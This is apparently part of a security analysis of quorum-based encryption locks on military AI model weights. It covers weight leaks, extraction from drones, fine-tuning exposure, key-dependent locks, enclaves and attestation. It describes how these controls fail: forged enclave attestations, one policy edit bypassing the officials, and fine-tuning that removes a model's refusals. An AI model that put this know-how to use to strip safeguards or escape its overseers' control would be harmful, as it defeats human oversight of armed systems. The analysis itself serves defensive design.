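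An armed force could set a much tighter limit on outgoing data than a company with millions of customers. If the central model's orders and reports come to 10 GB a day, a limit at that level would mean a thief needed 80 days to send out the full file, or 20 days for the 4-bit version. The limit would do little to protect the on-board model, whose 4-bit version would take under ten hours to send.

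Speed limits also don't stop someone from sending out the 32-byte data key or carrying out a drive, since they apply only to network traffic and the key is so small. By May 2025, Anthropic had introduced the temporary access it had planned for its staff, with a second person approving each request. This resembles a quorum of two and has the same weakness, which is that an employee keeps any copy made before the permission expires.

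Anthropic's standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, who include anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The administrators of a server running an unlocked model are therefore among them. ai.rud.is reports that, according to Anthropic, no frontier developer can currently keep out sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

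### Leaks by people who had permission

In the two leaks that RAND counted, the weights got out after their owners had shared them on purpose.

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Within another week, a programmer had published free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

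In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong language model under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was one of Mistral's older models and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was compressed and had a watermark, which can help trace a leak but can't undo it.

The models in both cases are long out of date. The cases are good evidence that nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. They are weaker evidence of how likely a leak is after an unlock, because Meta and Mistral had given their weights to outsiders, whereas the officials would release weights to one guarded server.

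No later leak of a leading company's secret weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. Unauthorized access is easier to stop when the weights stay on the company's machines, as an incident in April 2026 shows. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at outside data-labeling companies obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic was able to contain the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it because the contractors had been sending requests to Anthropic's machines and had never held the weights.

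The lack of confirmed leaks since 2024 is only weak reassurance. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone published the files. A faction planning a coup would have strong reason to keep its copy secret.

### Weights on devices in the field

If the force has 1,000 drones, a single decision to unlock the on-board model puts readable weights on all of them. Suppose each drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking its weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks them within the year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

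Phones provided early evidence of how well such devices protect secrets. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. Of these, 41 percent did not protect their models at all. The researchers used fairly simple methods to monitor the apps as they ran, and extracted models from 66 percent of those that did use protection. An app may encrypt its stored model, but it has to decrypt the model on a phone that someone else controls.

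In April 2026, Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, got a similar result on hardware closer to a drone's, the Jetson AGX Xavier. This is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other autonomous machines, and its main processor and AI accelerator share memory. Naskar loaded three small models, two for recognizing images and one for language, and recovered all their weights, byte for byte. This required administrator rights on the board but no software flaw or special equipment.

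The weights in the experiment were already readable in memory, as they would be after an approved unlock, so no lock had to be defeated. The person reading them also had full control of the operating system. A drone's owner normally has that control from the start, but an enemy who captures the drone would first have to get it or attack the memory chips directly. The models were also small. One of them, ResNet-18, takes up 46.8 megabytes, about 1/340 the size of the on-board model. A larger model would take longer to read out, but nothing in the result suggests that size alone would protect it.

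Naskar also proposes a chip design that would decrypt weights only inside the accelerator, but so far it exists only as calculations and as measurements on other hardware.

A drone that must restart without contacting the officials has to carry the data key itself. An enemy who captures it switched off then holds both the encrypted weights and the key, so the secrecy of the weights depends on how well the drone's hardware hides the 32-byte key.

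### Does one unlock end the check permanently?

An unlock creates an opportunity to copy the weights, which may go unused. If the administrators are honest and the server is uncompromised, the weights exist only in encrypted form again once the model is shut down. The quorum then has as much power as before, but it can no longer be certain of that. Network records can make a large transfer look unlikely, but they can't rule out that someone wrote down the data key.

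Whoever has a copy still needs several other things to use it, and an outside thief is in a very different position from an army that owns the machines.

| What the copier needs | Outside thief | Army that owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the readable weights | Must break in or recruit an insider | Can give orders to the administrators |
| A way to take them out | Must get past guards and network limits | Can save them to a disk in the same building |
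| Chips for the central model | At least ten, or three for the 4-bit version | Already has them |
| Software | Can adapt public software to run the model, but would have to write the link to any weapons | Has already installed both |
| Machines that obey | Has none | Has them, if the crews cooperate |

Needing chips does little to limit even the thief, who could rent ten for $20 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Lacking armed machines is a far greater limit, although a thief without any could still study the on-board model for weaknesses or sell it.

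Almost none of the limits in the table apply to the army. It may not need to copy anything at first. If a faction takes over the data center while the central model is running, the weights are already in the chips and the officials cannot withdraw their approval, so the faction only has to keep the power on. It would still want a saved copy in case of a crash, but writing one takes less than three minutes at 5 GB per second, a typical speed for a few fast drives, and the limits on outgoing traffic would not apply.

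Digital signatures don't help much here either. Many devices refuse to run software without a valid signature from an approved source, and the officials could require the same for weights. This would stop the faction from installing altered weights, as long as it couldn't replace the checking software. But the original signature is also valid for an exact copy. To tell the two situations apart, the drones would have to require something new from the officials each time.

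The people who fuel and load the drones and keep the data center running might still refuse. But the lock was meant to replace reliance on their refusal, a safeguard that weakens as machines take over such work, so it would be circular to count on the crews to make up for the lock's shortcomings.

The other limit is the copy's age, but as with copies left over from training, this matters little to a faction that faces civilians instead of a foreign army. "Permanently" is therefore too strong for an unlock that leaks to an outsider, but close to accurate for one that a disloyal owner of the machines exploits. Even then, it applies only to the model the officials unlocked, because threshold decryption keeps later models with their own data keys locked. How much this protection helps depends on how quickly the old copy falls behind and whether the faction can improve it without the officials'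 help.

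## Fine-tuning, updates and locks built into the model

Armed forces rarely keep a model unchanged for long. When opponents build new decoys or engineers fit new cameras, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on recent data. Each round of fine-tuning gives somebody access to the weights in readable form again.

### Why an adapter still needs the whole model

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and needs as much memory as the original training. To save memory, engineers often freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The two-weight model from earlier shows why the frozen weights still can't stay encrypted.

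That model multiplies its input by a = 3 and then by b = 2, so an input of 1 gives 6 where the correct output is 5. Training an adapter leaves both weights frozen and adds one new number to the first, a correction c that starts at zero. The output is now 1 × (3 + c) × 2, and the software must read both frozen weights to calculate it and find the error. The gradient for c is the error times b, or 1 × 2 = 2, because c affects the output only through b. With the same step size as before, a tenth, c becomes −0.2 and the output becomes 5.6.

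The same holds for large models. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues point out in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) that adapter training still has to trace the error back through all the frozen layers.

The most common kind of adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces Wx + B(Ax). Suppose W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or 268,435,456 numbers. With an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows and 16,384 columns, and B has 16,384 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 262,144 numbers, so the adapter adds 524,288 numbers, about 0.2 percent as many as W has.

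At that ratio, an adapter for the whole central model would take up about 1.6 GB. The on-board model has smaller matrices, so its adapter is larger relative to the model's size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 adds 0.8 percent, or about 125 megabytes (MB) for the whole model.

Full fine-tuning of the on-board model needs 128 GB of memory. Training an adapter instead needs about 17 GB plus some working space, which fits on one good gaming graphics card. Almost all of the 17 GB is the original model, unencrypted. Protected hardware or encrypted computation might avoid this exposure, but ordinary fine-tuning software can't.

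### One update, step by step

Suppose the drones keep mistaking a new decoy for a real truck. There is no published update procedure for a quorum-locked model, but standard parts would fit together roughly like this:

| Step | Who does it | What the officials approve | Where new plaintext appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and label new images | Crews and analysts | Nothing | Nowhere |
| Decrypt the current model | Fine-tuning machines, using five partial results | Access for a named machine and purpose | Fine-tuning machines |
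| Train the update | Developer | Nothing further | The same machines, and any unencrypted checkpoints |
| Test it | A separate team | Another unlock | Test machines |
| Encrypt it under a new data key | Developer, using the officials' public key | Nothing | Nowhere |
| Release it | Officials | The exact file that passed the tests | Nowhere |
| Install it | Each drone | Nothing further | Every drone |

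The officials should approve a fingerprint of the release file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Otherwise the developer could send the drones a version the testers never saw.

The developer also has a reason to keep a readable copy between updates, so that it doesn't have to ask the officials each time. If the officials allow this, the developer can train the next version without them, and they still control only its release.

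Many organizations may need access for training. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that more than 100 companies can train models on its battlefield data, and that a separate platform offers 5 million labeled frames. According to UNITED24 Media, developers submit their code to a secure platform that does the training, and they can't copy the data out. A force with a quorum lock could protect its weights the same way, by accepting developers' code and releasing only encrypted models.

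Checking an update doesn't always require a copy of the model's weights. In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the US, announced a trial scheme for accrediting AI models. According to *NGA launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024), accreditation evaluates how a program develops and tests its models. Reviewers could do much of that from records, although somebody still has to run the tests.

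### Sending a whole model or an adapter

The developer can send the drones a complete new model or only an encrypted adapter for the model they already have. At 10 megabits per second, the 16 GB model takes 3.6 hours to send and the 125 MB adapter takes 100 seconds. The difference matters for machines with brief or poor connections. The US Navy now updates some underwater drones remotely when they surface, instead of taking them out of the water, according to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*.

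An adapter is useless without the original model, but someone who copied the original last year can update that copy by stealing the adapter, which is small enough to take in a tenth of a second over a fast link. If the officials instead send a complete new model under its own data key, the thief has to steal that whole model too. Adapters also require the drones to keep using the old model, so the officials can't retire its data key. If they suspect a leak, they should replace the whole model despite the extra transmission.

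### How often forces update their models

Armed forces don't appear to publish regular counts of model updates, but some figures exist for how long an update takes. The US Navy uses AI models on underwater drones to find mines. Updating these models to recognize a new type of mine used to take up to six months. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports that the software company Domino Data Lab says it has cut this to days. Domino has an interest in the claim, since its Navy contract is worth up to $100 million, but gCaptain gives a similar figure from the Navy project itself, a drop from six months to less than a week.

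In Ukraine, small models on cheap chips can be retrained quickly as conditions change, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

Large models from commercial vendors follow a different schedule. In a January 2026 memorandum, the US Department of War (2026) ordered that the latest models be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. The department wrote that it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Microsoft had needed 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The department also replaces models completely. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked move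 of all classified AI work to other companies' models. A complete replacement doesn't require unlocking the old model, but the new one comes with its own training copies.

An update that takes a week could happen at most about 52 times a year. The table counts two exposures per update, one on the fine-tuning machines and one on the test machines. The last column reuses the illustrative one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak, this time for each exposure.

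| Pace of updates | Exposures a year in training and testing | Installations a year on 1,000 drones | Chance of a leak from training or testing within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 4 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Every month | 24 | 12,000 | 21% |
| Every week | 104 | 52,000 | 65% |

These numbers are for one model. Maven, a US military program that uses AI to identify targets, has many models because its developers can tailor them to different situations, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. Ten models updated weekly would mean 1,040 exposures a year in training and testing.

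Weekly updates would also burden the officials, who would have to rule on about three requests a week for each model if training, testing and release each needed separate approval. People who approve that many requests will probably stop reading them closely, or ask an assistant to read them. Training and testing on the same machines would eliminate one approval and one exposure per update, but the testers would have to trust the developer's machines.

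### What an old copy is still worth

An update replaces the model on the drones that receive it but, like a new key, does not affect a copy on someone's disk. The drones could reject any version older than the one installed, as many phones do, but a faction that controls the drones may be able to replace the software that checks the version.

The holder of a copy can also improve it. Meta trained the two Llama 3.1 models from the earlier cost comparison on about 15 trillion tokens each. At the same rate, training on another 100 million tokens, a generous amount for fine-tuning, would take about 10 chip-hours for the on-board model and 200 for the central one. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $20 and $400. Labeled data and skilled staff would cost far more, but an army that operates the cameras already has the recordings and may employ the analysts.

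Fine-tuning can also remove restrictions. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 language models with published weights against nine kinds of tampering, and the defenses developers had added during safety training mostly failed. If the developer had trained the on-board model to refuse to fire on unarmed crowds, a faction with the weights could probably fine-tune it to remove that refusal. Giving an old model the general abilities of a successor trained with far more data and computing power would be much harder, because the faction would have to repeat much of the successor's training.

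Old models lose value fastest when the surroundings or the targets change. The Institute for the Study of War judges that the AI on current Russian and Ukrainian drones cannot adapt to battlefield conditions without human help and fine-tuning. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that preparing drones trained to find Russian mines in the Baltic to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz would once have taken a year and now takes a week. According to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, existing software was built for uniform seabeds with little marine life and struggles to tell targets from clutter near the coast.

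A foreign thief without recordings from the new area would therefore be left with an aging model. A faction inside the army has those recordings, so the faster methods would help it too.

The model's age matters much less in a coup at home, because civilians don't redesign their vehicles to fool a camera. Loyal army units might be harder to target if the model has learned to treat the army's own vehicles as friendly. But the army has plenty of pictures of its own vehicles, so fine-tuning could fix this too.

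### Early models that needed a key

If copies can't be recalled, another option is to make them useless without a key. In 2020 and 2021, researchers tried several ways of building such a lock into small image classifiers, mostly to protect companies from piracy.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, divided each picture into small blocks and used a secret key to shuffle the pixel values in every block. They trained a network on the shuffled pictures, so it works well only on pictures shuffled with the same key. With the right key, it classified 94.7 percent of test pictures correctly, compared with 95.5 percent for an unprotected network. With a wrong key, it classified 25.8 percent correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. The researchers also tested how well a thief could fine-tune the network to accept a different key. Fine-tuning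 on 1,000 pictures, or 2 percent of the training data, raised accuracy from 25.8 to 46.5 percent.

The key was also weak. The most accurate version used blocks of 2 by 2 pixels in three colors, which gives 12 numbers and about 479 million possible orders, few enough for a computer to try them all. Larger blocks allow far more keys but reduced accuracy.

*Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypted every weight after training, using parts of the standard cipher AES. The user supplies the key with each query. With a wrong key, the network did no better than chance, and fine-tuning on 10 percent of the training data didn't help. This is weaker than it sounds, because the encrypted weights were about as useful as random numbers and the largest network had only 1.25 million. A thief with that much data could discard the weights and train a small network from scratch.

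*AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) locks a model by changing only the few weights that matter most. Changing 23 to 48 weights reduced accuracy by 81 to 88 percentage points, and the key was a list of the changes. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the test pictures brought accuracy back to between 44 and 62 percent. A thief who knew the method could reach an accuracy of 56 to 64 percent. Accuracy was still rising when Xue and colleagues stopped the fine-tuning, although they called the lock robust.

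In a fourth design, by Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, a special chip stored the key, which reversed the sign of the sums that certain artificial neurons computed. The network was trained with those reversals, so it malfunctioned on other chips.

All four designs were tried on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes:

| Lock | Accuracy without the right key | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Pictures used for fine-tuning |
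|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled input | 26% | 46% | 1,000 |
| Deep-Lock | About 10% | About 10% | 5,000 |
| AdvParams | 11% | 44% | 1,000 |
| Key-dependent neurons | 70 to 80 points below normal | 79% | 5,000 |

The result for key-dependent neurons after fine-tuning comes from the original paper, as cited by Alam and Mukhopadhyay. The amounts of data differ, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

### Whether newer locks survive fine-tuning

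Recent designs apply keys to language models. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) trains a model on examples with and without a secret key and scrambles its internal signals, so that a query without the key gets only a dummy response. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses keys to protect private data that a model has memorized. Attackers without a valid key picked the right name from 50 candidates between 4 and 16 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing, so the lock still leaked a little information. These attackers only queried the model, whereas someone with the weights could retrain it.

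*Locket* (2025) avoids secret keys because customers could share them. Instead, the provider attaches adapters that block whatever a customer hasn't paid for. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a thief with the weights could leave the adapters off.

Other researchers try to make the weights themselves hard to fine-tune. In the two-weight model, the owner could replace 3 and 2 with 0.003 and 2,000. The product is still 6, so the model works as before. But the gradient for the first weight is now 2,000, and one ordinary training step would change that weight from 0.003 to about −200 and ruin the model. The trick fails as soon as a thief notices the imbalance and rescales the weights. Sakamoto and colleagues found that an informed attacker can undo the known tricks of this kind with almost no effort. They report that *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight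 Safety* (2026), which studies a more elaborate way of reshaping the weights, acknowledges this too.

DLR-Lock replaces certain blocks of the model with chains of more than 100 thin layers that compute nearly the same thing. This adds little work when the model runs on long inputs but a lot during training, because training has to keep each intermediate result or calculate it again, while a running model can discard it after use.

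In a test on a language model with 600 million weights, fine-tuning the locked version to a given quality took 4.8 times as many tokens as fine-tuning the original. Each token also needed a third more computation, so total computation rose at least 6.4-fold. With unoptimized software, fine-tuning took 109 times as long. The locked version never got as good as the fine-tuned original. Locking also made the model somewhat less capable, lowering its score on a broad knowledge test from 40.3 to 36.8 percent.

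If these ratios held for the on-board model, the $20 of fine-tuning would cost between $130 and $2,200, an increase too small to matter to an army. A thief could also convert the model back into its ordinary form once, for roughly what the lock cost to make, and share the result. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that no lock of this kind can stop someone who can afford to train a comparable model. More importantly for the officials, DLR-Lock has no key and doesn't stop anyone from running the model as it is.

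*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering the training data so that the model never learns certain dangerous things. The filtered models withstood more hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Filtering makes sense for knowledge that a model doesn't need, such as how to make a biological weapon, but not for finding targets, which an armed drone has to be able to do.

So far, fine-tuning-resistant locks make adapting a stolen model harder but do not prevent it. There is no good evidence that the newer key-based locks can stop a thief who has the weights, suitable data and enough chips.

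### Does a key-dependent model avoid plaintext?

Critics often object that these locks still leave the real weights in memory. This is true of AdvParams, which restores them before the model runs. Alam and Mukhopadhyay reply that Deep-Lock decrypts the weights separately for every query and never leaves the unlocked model in memory. That shortens each exposure, but the processor still needs every weight's true value to do the multiplication. A drone that analyzes thirty pictures a second would be decrypting weights almost constantly.

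The objection doesn't apply to shuffled inputs or key-dependent neurons. These methods keep the weights in the same form during training, storage and use, so there is nothing to decrypt. Someone who steals only the weights gets a model that works badly.

This could even help protect the training team's copies. A separate office could hold the shuffling key and give the developer only shuffled pictures, so that the developer's checkpoints would be of little use without that office. Nobody appears to have tested this. The developer could try to get around the shuffling by fine-tuning a checkpoint on its own pictures, or by working out the shuffle from the fact that neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors.

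The model needs its key for every input, so a drone that shuffles its own camera images has to have the whole key on board, even if the officials split it into seven shares. Anyone who can read the drone's memory can copy the key and the weights, and the copies will work together indefinitely, as after any other unlock. A leaked shuffling key is also harder to replace than an ordinary one, because the developer has to retrain the model.

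Deep-Lock has the same difficulty, and Alam and Mukhopadhyay propose keeping its master key in a tamper-resistant chip that they assume an attacker can't read. The design with key-dependent neurons also relies on hardware to hide the key. With either design, the officials would have to trust a chip to use the key without revealing it to the machine's owner.

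## Decrypting only inside protected hardware

Some of the locks built into models relied on a chip that could use a key without revealing it to the machine's owner. An enclave, a hardware-isolated area, extends this protection to the whole computation. If it works as intended, the officials can send the data key to one program on one machine, and the people who run that machine never see the key or the readable weights.

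### Releasing the key, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design. An ordinary program on the server starts the enclave and carries messages in and out, but it can't read the enclave's memory. The key then reaches the enclave as follows:

1. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the code inside it. Changing a single instruction would give a different fingerprint.
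2. **Attestation.** The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. The hardware signs a statement containing the code's fingerprint and the public key.
3. **Check.** The enclave sends this statement and the wrapped data key to a key service. The service checks that a genuine chip signed the statement and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved programs.
4. **Release.** The service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
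5. **Decryption.** The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, copies in the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its own memory.

An administrator who records every message in this exchange still cannot learn the data key, because the private key exists only inside the enclave. The recording is also useless after a restart, because the enclave generates a new key pair.

Large models also need AI chips, which are separate from the main processor, so each chip has to produce its own signed statement before it receives any weights. On NVIDIA's H100, the main processor and the AI chip then agree on a session key and encrypt everything that passes between them (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*).

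### Where the quorum fits

The reference design has one key service and no quorum. Officials could be added at two points, the approval of the code and the release of the key:

| What five officials approve | How often | What others can still do without them |
|---|---|---|
| The code's fingerprint | Once per software version | Start the approved program at any time, on any suitable machine |
| The release of the key | At every start | Substitute a program that copies the weights once the key arrives |
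| Both | At every start, for listed code only | Keep a model running after an approved start |

Approving both is the best option, and threshold decryption makes it possible without a central key service. Each official's device checks the signed statement, calculates a partial result and encrypts that result with the enclave's public key. In the earlier example, holder 1 would encrypt c² and holder 3 would encrypt c¹. Only the enclave could then combine the two results and remove the mask from the data key. This prevents the server's administrator from writing down the data key, as they could in an ordinary unlock.

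The officials' devices have to check the statements correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as a challenging engineering task. If a device accepts a statement it should reject, an attacker can swap in a malicious program. Seven devices running the same checking software would all make the same mistake, so the officials would be safer if their devices used several independently written versions.

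### How one edit can bypass five officials

A central key service is more convenient. It holds the wrapping key and never releases it, and a written policy determines who may ask it to decrypt something. The requirement for the officials' approval then becomes one rule in that policy.

An administrator who can edit the policy can delete the rule, add another program to the approved list, or allow requests from outside any enclave. None of these changes requires an official to lose a share or anyone to break encryption. A developer's cloud account has the same weakness.

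If the developer runs the key service on a separate machine, someone who takes over the cloud account can no longer edit the policy, but whoever controls the new machine may be able to. The service can also run inside its own enclave, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a service running in one would lose its key whenever it restarted. The officials could avoid this problem by keeping their shares on their own devices.

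The list of approved code needs the same protection as the key, so any change to it should also require five of the seven officials. Removing old entries is as important as adding new ones, because if an approved program turns out to have a flaw, an attacker can run the old version, whose fingerprint is still valid, and use the flaw to reach the weights. The officials' devices should also refuse any enclave in debug mode, because developers can look inside it.

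### What the officials have to trust instead

With an enclave, the officials no longer need to trust the server's administrators, but they must trust the program inside the enclave. That program can read all the weights, so someone has to check that it never sends them out. This check is manageable because the program only loads and runs a model. It can stay small, contain no secrets and serve many models with few changes.

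Auditors read source code, but computers run a compiled version that could contain something extra. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't favor any one way to check for this, but a reproducible build suits a quorum well because each official's experts can compile the published source themselves and confirm that they get exactly the same file. If the build can't be reproduced, they can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or rely on a version that a trusted outside group has built and checked.

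An enclave's security also depends on its tools. At a security conference in 2016, researchers showed that the setup process for one kind of enclave downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have replaced them.

The fingerprint also has to cover everything that can run. A researcher's post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes an attack called BadAML that uses tables the host machine supplies at startup. These tables can contain instructions that the protected system runs with access to its private memory. According to the post, no signed reference values exist for the tables on Google's cloud, so a customer can't tell whether they are harmless. A single insider with the right access might be able to carry out such an attack without opening a server.

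Finally, the officials have to trust the chip maker. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100 and certifies the matching public key. Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of the private keys during manufacturing. But anyone who controlled the company's certification keys could certify a fake chip, and the officials' devices would accept its statements. NVIDIA, or a government that can give it secret orders, could in effect bypass all seven officials.

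The usual way to check an H100's statement is through NVIDIA's online service, which also looks up whether the chip's certificate has been revoked. Isolated military networks can check statements locally, but their revocation lists may be out of date.

### What one unlock gives away now

In a sound enclave, an approved unlock gives the administrators neither the weights nor the data key. A new key can't undo a copy once somebody has obtained all the weights in readable form, but here nobody has. When the enclave stops, it loses its memory and its private key. Restarting the model then takes five new partial results, so the officials keep their control after the unlock.

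They still can't end a session that has begun, so a faction that seizes the data center can use the running model until the hardware fails. At the failure rate Meta reported, a group of ten chips would run for roughly seven months before failing. A shorter limit would require approvals that expire, enforced by a clock or counter that the machine's owner can't reset.

The program must also never save the data key to speed up restarts, or the faction could restart the model without anyone else's help. An enclave for serving doesn't protect the weights while the developer fine-tunes or tests the model on ordinary machines.

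### The cost of serving a model

Encryption slows a model down mostly where data leaves a chip, because calculations inside the chip run at nearly full speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, comparing protected and unprotected runs on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) report tests on the older H100.

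| Measured by | Hardware and software | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200 chips, well configured | Output about 1.5 to 3 percent lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 chip, standard software | Output 34 to 39 percent lower |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Output 4 to 8 percent lower |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 in Google's cloud | Unprotected mode 11.5 to 21 percent faster |

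The large gap between the two B200 results comes from software. The main processor sends the AI chip many small commands, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Another fix lets the chip keep working while results travel back to the main processor, but it wasn't yet standard in the main serving software when Asad and Grunseid wrote.

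Even well-configured systems slow down more on some tasks. The slowdown on eight chips could reach about 14 percent when inputs are long and answers are short, which may be typical of a model that reads many reports and issues brief orders. A force could make up for that with a few more chips, so speed is no longer a strong argument against serving a locked model in enclaves.

### The cost of training

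Training is harder because the chips constantly exchange data. In the most common arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model, works on different examples and shares its gradients with the others after every pass.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this becomes slow. The chips pass pieces of the gradients around a ring. With n chips, one exchange takes 2(n − 1) steps. In each step, every chip encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, for a total of 4(n − 1) operations per chip. Training GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, took 142 exchanges per pass, so with four chips, each chip performed 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations per pass.

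On four chips, a training pass took 8.68 times as long with protection as without it, on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. On eight chips, the figures rose to 16 and 81.8. Sending the gradients in a few large batches instead of many small ones reduced the figure for GPT-2-XL on four chips to 3.03.

These numbers are estimates of how protected hardware would perform. NVIDIA hadn't yet released the software for protected training on several chips, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on ordinary chips. They could check it against real protected hardware only on a single H100, which provides little evidence about encryption between chips.

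Asad and Grunseid measured a far smaller slowdown on real B200 chips. Training took 11 to 13 percent longer for two models of about 40 billion weights, or 24 percent longer with a more compact number format. They also divided the work between the chips differently, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but their results are the better guide to current hardware.

Their server had only eight chips, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384. Neither study measured training across several servers. AI chips can normally send data straight to the network, but NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this. The data has to go through the main processor at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries only about 10 GB per second for each chip. Lee and colleagues expect this to become a major bottleneck. A planned standard for connecting protected devices could remove the detour.

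Together, the eight B200 chips have about 1,460 GB of usable memory. That is plenty to fully fine-tune the on-board model, which takes 128 GB, and probably enough to train an adapter for the central model. Fully fine-tuning the central model takes 6.4 TB, or at least 35 chips on five servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a newer system that treats 72 AI chips as one protected area, which should be large enough. Training the central model from scratch would still need many of these systems, so the 10 to 13 percent figure can't simply be applied to the $62 million training cost.

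### Are the weights encrypted in the AI chip's memory?

Two papers from 2026 disagree on whether weights stay encrypted in the chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Jain, Go and Mahajan write in *CloakLM* that NVIDIA only restricts access to the memory, which holds the weights in plaintext.

NVIDIA's own description of the H100 supports Jain and colleagues. According to Nertney, the chip copies encrypted data into its internal memory, decrypts it there and processes it. A firewall blocks outside access, and the chip wipes its memory before a new user takes over. A passing mention of keys for "GPU memories" leaves a little doubt about whether data in that memory is unencrypted, but Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, also describes everything inside the H100 as plaintext.

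Among newer chips, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its memory, which is outside the chip's package, according to release notes from August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). The notes contain no such statement for the B200 or the H100. The B200 therefore probably works like the H100, with readable weights behind access controls, although the notes don't confirm this.

In the H100, the memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, so reading it directly would mean either getting past the firewall or probing inside the package. Either is probably much harder than attacking the removable memory of an ordinary server. CloakLM adds another obstacle by scattering the weights across the memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. Its designers aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and they assume that the attacker doesn't control the server's operating system. That assumption fails if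 the attacker is an army that owns the server.

The connections between chips are also exposed on Hopper chips such as the H100, because NVIDIA's mode for linking eight of them leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Eight H100s with 80 GB each have 640 GB of memory, so they could run the 800 GB central model only in compressed form. The B200 server encrypted this traffic and had room for the full model.

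### What physical attacks have shown

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the enclaves of current Intel and AMD processors. They placed a home-made device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The equipment, much of it available second-hand, cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

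Researchers extracted the key used for attestations from an Intel server with every security update installed. With that key, they could sign attestations for programs that weren't running in an enclave. NVIDIA's scheme relies on the main processor's enclave, so it failed too. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running AI software without protection.

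The researchers didn't copy a large model out of an AI chip, but an attacker could defeat a quorum lock without doing that. With a forged statement, the attacker could present an ordinary program as the approved enclave. At the next approved unlock, five officials would encrypt their partial results for the attacker, who would then have the 32-byte data key and could decrypt the whole file. The officials would believe that the weights had stayed inside protected hardware.

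Besides using forgery, Chuang and colleagues took a secret directly from an enclave in a blockchain network. That secret gave them the master key that all the network's machines shared. A data key that decrypts the same model on many servers would carry a similar risk.

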